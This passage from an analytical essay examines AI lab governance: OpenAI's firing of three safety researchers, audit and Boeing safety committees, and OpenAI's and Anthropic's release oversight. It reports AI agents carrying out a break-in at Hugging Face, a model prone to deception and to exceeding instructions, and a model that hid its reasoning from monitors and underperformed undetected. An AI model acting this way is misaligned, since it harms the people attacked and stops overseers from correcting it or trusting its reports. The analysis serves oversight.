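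Koch also criticizes OpenAI for disclosing the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. This criticism is less fair, because OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible. It had failed to detect their role, much as Anthropic missed its fourth break-in. Only the delay after OpenAI found out is evidence about its candour.

Labs could make this easy to judge by publishing three dates for each incident: when it began, when they found it, and when they told the people affected. A short wait can be justified, for example to fix a flaw that others could exploit. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) says OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organizations affected, so some of the later disclosures may have resulted from a more careful search.

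### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees: Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had both worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR.

OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broke the trust essential to its work (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). OpenAI later told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

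The three replied with a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, and they denied leaking a story about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor. Each also gave a separate account:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, without details and never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. According to the letter, the company was still writing its policies for the investigation as it went along.
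- **Balesni** was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says senior people knew of this work, and that he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

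OpenAI has published no specifics. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's comment to NPR suggests that the contact with outside evaluators was at least part of the reason. Legal concerns may keep a company from discussing former staff in public, but they would not usually prevent it from telling the employees what they were alleged to have done.

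Some of the evidence counts against the idea that OpenAI fired the three simply for speaking out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that in September Balesni had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. The letter mentions 394 OpenAI employees who signed a petition for slower development, and there is no report that the company dismissed them for it. The three also feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR. In November, however, OpenAI signed METR up for another assessment, with less access than Altman had promised.

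That evidence does little to settle whether OpenAI punished ordinary contact with assessors. The company had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. According to *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said his discussions with outsiders were normal at the company, and dozens of former colleagues agreed. If staff keep misjudging what contact is allowed, the company's rules are probably unclear. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but according to the letter they were still changing. Comparing the written policy in force at the time with the dates of the disputed messages would show who is right.

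SB 53 might not protect the three even if their account is correct. It covers warnings of danger made to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act. That list does not include private assessors such as METR.

### When security rules silence staff

OpenAI has good reasons to keep some information from thieves, attackers and competitors. The three researchers themselves wrote that the leak about the new kind of model had undermined their work. An assessor's work also depends on a company's confidence that its secrets will be kept.

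But a rule can discourage people who have no intention of breaking it. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million if dismissed and thinks a frank message to an assessor carries a 5% chance of dismissal. The expected loss is $100,000, and the employee gains nothing personally from sending the message. A clearer rule that cut the chance to 0.5% would cut the expected loss to $10,000 without letting any more secrets out. Most of the deterrent comes from uncertainty about the rule, so a company can often reduce the deterrent by clarifying the rule, without loosening it. The researchers urged OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

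Staff might raise fewer concerns after October because the dismissals had frightened them or because there were fewer problems to report. To tell which, the lab would have to compare the number of concerns with an independent count of problems. If agents misbehaved as often as before but staff reported a smaller share of the incidents, and that share fell most among people who work with assessors, fear would be the likely explanation. If the share held steady while leaks of genuine secrets fell, the rules would be working as intended.

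An auditor could also compare the penalties for everyone who mishandled similar information over the past two years. If OpenAI gave warnings to staff who let slip product plans but dismissed those who shared too much with METR, the need for secrecy would not fully explain the dismissals. The auditor could then check how long staff wait for permission to share something with an assessor, and how often managers refuse.

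Staff may also change where they raise concerns. The two employees who had emailed OpenAI's executives eventually went to a journalist, and staff who trust the internal channel have less reason to do so.

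## Board committees and the power to stop a release

When executives reject a warning, the only people inside the company who can overrule them are its directors. The White House Accord asks each lab for an independent board committee on safety, and OpenAI already has one that can stop a release. A committee like this may have any of four things:

- **Information:** it hears about dangers in time to act, including those that executives would rather not mention.
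- **Expertise:** its members can tell whether the evidence in front of them is any good.
- **Independence:** its members don't stand to lose money, friends or their seats by saying no.
- **Authority:** work stops when the committee says so.

A board committee can have expertise without independence. The chairman of Enron's audit committee, Robert Jaedicke, was an accounting professor who had run Stanford's business school, but another member, John Wakeham, was also earning $6,000 a month from Enron as a consultant.

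### What Sarbanes-Oxley did for audit committees

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules for audit committees mostly deal with independence and authority. Every member of a listed company's audit committee must now be independent of the company, which rules out consulting fees like Wakeham's. The committee controls the outside auditor's contract and can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. The company need only disclose whether the committee includes a financial expert and, if it doesn't, explain why.

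Research only partly supports this emphasis. Klein (2002), in *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*, found that large American companies with less independent audit committees made more of the unusual accounting adjustments that can hide poor results. The effect was greatest where independent directors were in the minority. This finding supports having a majority of independent directors more strongly than it supports requiring every member to be independent.

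In *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (2005), Agrawal and Chadha compared 159 companies that had restated their earnings with similar companies that had not. The independence of the audit committee made no clear difference, but companies with a financial expert among their independent directors were less likely to have restated. Some of this effect is probably self-selection, because good experts may avoid badly run companies.

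*The Effect of Audit Committee Industry Expertise on Monitoring the Financial Reporting Process* (Cohen, Hoitash and colleagues, 2014) found that accounting experts on audit committees monitored financial reporting better if they also knew the company's industry. By analogy, a lab's committee probably needs people who know how companies train and test models, not just people with experience of managing risk.

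A director can meet the legal definition of independence and still be the chief executive's friend. Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014) found in *The Audit Committee* that companies whose audit committee members had friendship ties to the chief executive bought less auditing and manipulated their earnings more.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act did less to ensure that audit committees received the information they needed, though such information had been important at WorldCom. The internal auditor Cynthia Cooper reported the false entries to the chairman of the audit committee, and the board fired the chief financial officer within weeks. The committee's authority was useful because someone inside the company could find the problem and bypass the executive responsible for it.

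### Boeing's safety committee

Boeing is the best test of whether a board committee can improve safety, because it created one after a disaster and outsiders then examined the results closely. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors, and in 2021 a Delaware judge let the case go ahead, noting that no board committee had been responsible for airplane safety. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

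By then the board had set up an Aerospace Safety Committee, first chaired by a retired admiral. The board later added directors who knew aviation well, including a former airline pilot and a former head of GE's jet engine business. Boeing's engineers began reporting to the chief engineer instead of to the executives who ran each aircraft programme. Boeing also built a safety management system, which is a set of company-wide procedures for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking that the remedies work.

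Congress had meanwhile told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to convene a panel of outside experts. The panel held more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents. It reported in February 2024:

- **Understanding.** Boeing's written procedures matched international standards, but staff were often unsure of their own part in them. The procedures and training were complicated and kept changing.
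- **Reporting.** The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else about safety culture. Staff doubted that the reporting channels would protect people who used them.
- **Retaliation.** Some Boeing engineers approve work on the FAA's behalf. The reorganization had made it harder for managers to punish them, but managers could still do so through pay and decisions about whom to furlough.

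This is a clear case of decoupling. The panel had started work almost a year before Boeing's next serious accident, so hindsight can't explain much of what it found.

That accident happened on January 5, 2024, when a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and that nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing required workers to record such removals, but no one had recorded this one. In 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's failure to properly train, guide and supervise its factory workers. It also found that the company's safety management system had not adequately identified and reduced risks.

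FAA auditors who visited after the accident failed Boeing on 33 of 89 checks of 737 production, according to The New York Times. In September 2025 the agency proposed about $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It said an engineer acting for the FAA had decided that a plane did not meet the standards, and a Boeing employee had pressed the engineer to sign it off anyway so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Boeing has made some progress since, and in October 2025 the FAA let it raise 737 production from 38 a month to 42.

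Boeing's committee had expertise and the board's authority. It seems to have lacked information, since directors can't ask about missing bolts if no one recorded removing them. But Boeing is only one company, and it might have done worse without the committee. A board committee also can't change a factory's habits by itself in four years. Boeing's case suggests that such a committee depends heavily on what staff dare to report, and that creating one does little to make them report more.

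### How OpenAI decides to release a model

OpenAI's staff test a model before release and write one report on what it can do and another on its safeguards and the remaining risk. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees. According to the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, the group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand further reports, and the board can reverse the decision.

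Outsiders know little about the advisory group. The framework did not name its members, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out.

OpenAI's board committee on safety has gained power since it began. OpenAI (2024) announced in May 2024 that the committee would make recommendations to the full board. Sam Altman was one of its leaders, so he helped oversee decisions he made as chief executive. He left the committee in September 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*), and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) gave the committee and the full board the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

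The committee's current powers come from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, which turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) under the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the committee inside the nonprofit and confirms that the committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. When directors of the for-profit company decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not investors' returns.

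OpenAI can't easily take these powers away. It must notify the attorney general of any material change to the committee's authority, neither side can end the memorandum alone, and disputes go to a California court. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar commitments.

It is still unclear whether OpenAI needs the committee's approval before a release or only has to stop if the committee objects. Under the memorandum, the committee is to have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the nonprofit and the company. The release procedure published six months earlier has no step that requires the committee's approval. The distinction between approving and objecting matters when directors are busy or unsure, because a release that needs their approval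 has to wait, while one they can only object to goes ahead in the meantime.

OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the older procedure instead of settling this. It also says that material changes to the framework will go to the committee "for oversight", whereas in 2024 OpenAI said that the committee would approve its new safety framework for launches.

### Two boards with mostly the same directors

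The nonprofit can appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors. But nine of the nonprofit's own 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring. The memorandum guarantees only two nonprofit directors who are not on the company's board, Kolter and one other.

The other nine directors serve on both boards and owe different duties to each. OpenAI must train them on those duties every year, which is reasonable but probably does little to change their incentives. Two directors appointed to both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026). The report card adds that Adam D'Angelo, whom OpenAI named to the safety committee in 2024, owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI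 signed a $20 billion contract with it.

Paul Christiano filled the second nonprofit-only seat in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, also put him on the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He keeps his government post but will not take part in its work on OpenAI or on model evaluations.

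The report card suggests that the timing of the appointment, soon after the Hugging Face incident, looks like public relations. That may be partly true, but a company that only wanted to satisfy the memorandum could have picked someone who knew much less about the subject. If research on audit committees is a guide, adding an industry expert should help more than adding another independent generalist.

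The quality of the committee's information is harder to judge. As chair, Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives whatever the board receives, but this access doesn't show him anything executives withhold from the board. The committee can demand reports, but it has to know what to ask for. Executives reportedly rejected two employees' warnings about unmonitored tests, and there is no public sign that those warnings reached the committee.

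Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that about 200 people work on safety there (Lopatto and Field, 2026), but they work for the company that the committee is supposed to oversee. The committee would benefit more from a few staff of its own, with access to incident logs and the right to talk to engineers in confidence, than from another formal power. The internal team that the Accord calls for could do this job if it reported directly to the committee.

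### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic instead relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, explains that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, but people who buy them have very little say in how the company is run.

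This protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want riskier releases, but it also means shareholders worried about safety can't do much. The main check on the founders is the trust, and the founders helped choose its first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that executives defer to the board. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, left the decision to the chief executive and a designated safety officer, who were to inform the board and the trust before going ahead.

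| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust and board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | The chair sees what the company's board sees, and the committee can demand reports | Under the 2024 policy, executives told the board and trust before a release |
| Expertise | Kolter and Christiano are both AI researchers | The trustees named so far have mostly come from charities and public policy |
| Independence | Two of the nonprofit's 11 directors do not sit on the company's board | Trustees have no financial stake, but founders helped pick the first ones and elect three directors |
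| Authority over a release | Can halt it, even below the company's thresholds | No explicit rule, but the trust can replace a majority of the board |
| What directors must weigh on safety | Only the mission | Shareholders, people the company affects, and its public benefit mission |

OpenAI has the clearer rule for stopping a release, while the people with the most power over Anthropic's board have less money at stake. The trust's main power is to replace directors, which is a drastic way to settle a modest disagreement. Trustees who want two more weeks of testing could replace the directors, who could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's old board had only a similarly drastic power in November 2023, and lost when it used it. A committee that can ask for a short delay is more likely to use its power.

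The trust may be able to persuade directors privately, since they know who appoints them. But outsiders can't see the relationships this depends on. Anthropic could remove the doubt by stating in writing who can stop a release.

### When nobody uses the veto

OpenAI's committee has used its power at least a little. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had "formally requested a delay" twice, and that its questions had held up models on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, says he also reported no pushback. Sworn testimony is good evidence that the delays happened. But he did not say which models were delayed or for how long, and requests that management readily accepts don't show what would happen if management refused one. There is no public case of the committee stopping a release that Altman wanted to go ahead with, or of Anthropic's trustees using their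 powers to stop one.

If a board committee has never vetoed a release, the committee may be weak, or executives may not bring it anything it would reject. Suppose a lab prepares ten releases, two of which are unsafe. If executives expect a strict review, they fix those two first and the committee approves all ten. If they expect a lenient review, they submit the two as they are, and the committee still approves all ten. A lack of vetoes therefore doesn't show whether the committee is strict or lenient.

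OpenAI decided in September 2026 to cancel the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it is hard to tell whether the board committee influenced the decision. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its instructions. The cancellation was a real change of plan, and probably a costly one. The committee may have objected, the staff may have expected it to object, or executives may simply have been cautious after a terrible summer.

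The same question applies to the release of GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor because it was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. A safety committee should have had questions about this, but the overview does not mention what the committee asked or decided.

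A short public record of each major release would go a long way towards telling a weak committee from an influential one. It could appear some months later, with confidential details removed, and it should cover:

- **The advice and the decision.** If the Safety Advisory Group, or its equivalent elsewhere, advised against a release and the chief executive went ahead, the committee faced a real test. If this happened several times and the committee never intervened, it is probably weak.
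- **The dates.** A committee that gets the evidence two days before a public launch has much less power than one that gets it a month before.
- **What changed before the review.** Earlier drafts of the safety case would show whether staff added safeguards because they expected the committee to ask for them. This is the best evidence that an unused veto is having an effect.
- **What the committee asked for.** The record should say how long each delay lasted, what it cost, and whether executives had wanted to go ahead.

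Outsiders should also be able to see what happened to warnings that were not part of a release decision. OpenAI did not intend to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so a committee that looked only at planned launches might never have discussed it. The memorandum also gives OpenAI's committee oversight of model development, so the record could list each serious incident during testing, with the date it happened and the date the committee heard about it. The power to halt a release would be of limited use if directors learned of most incidents from news reports.
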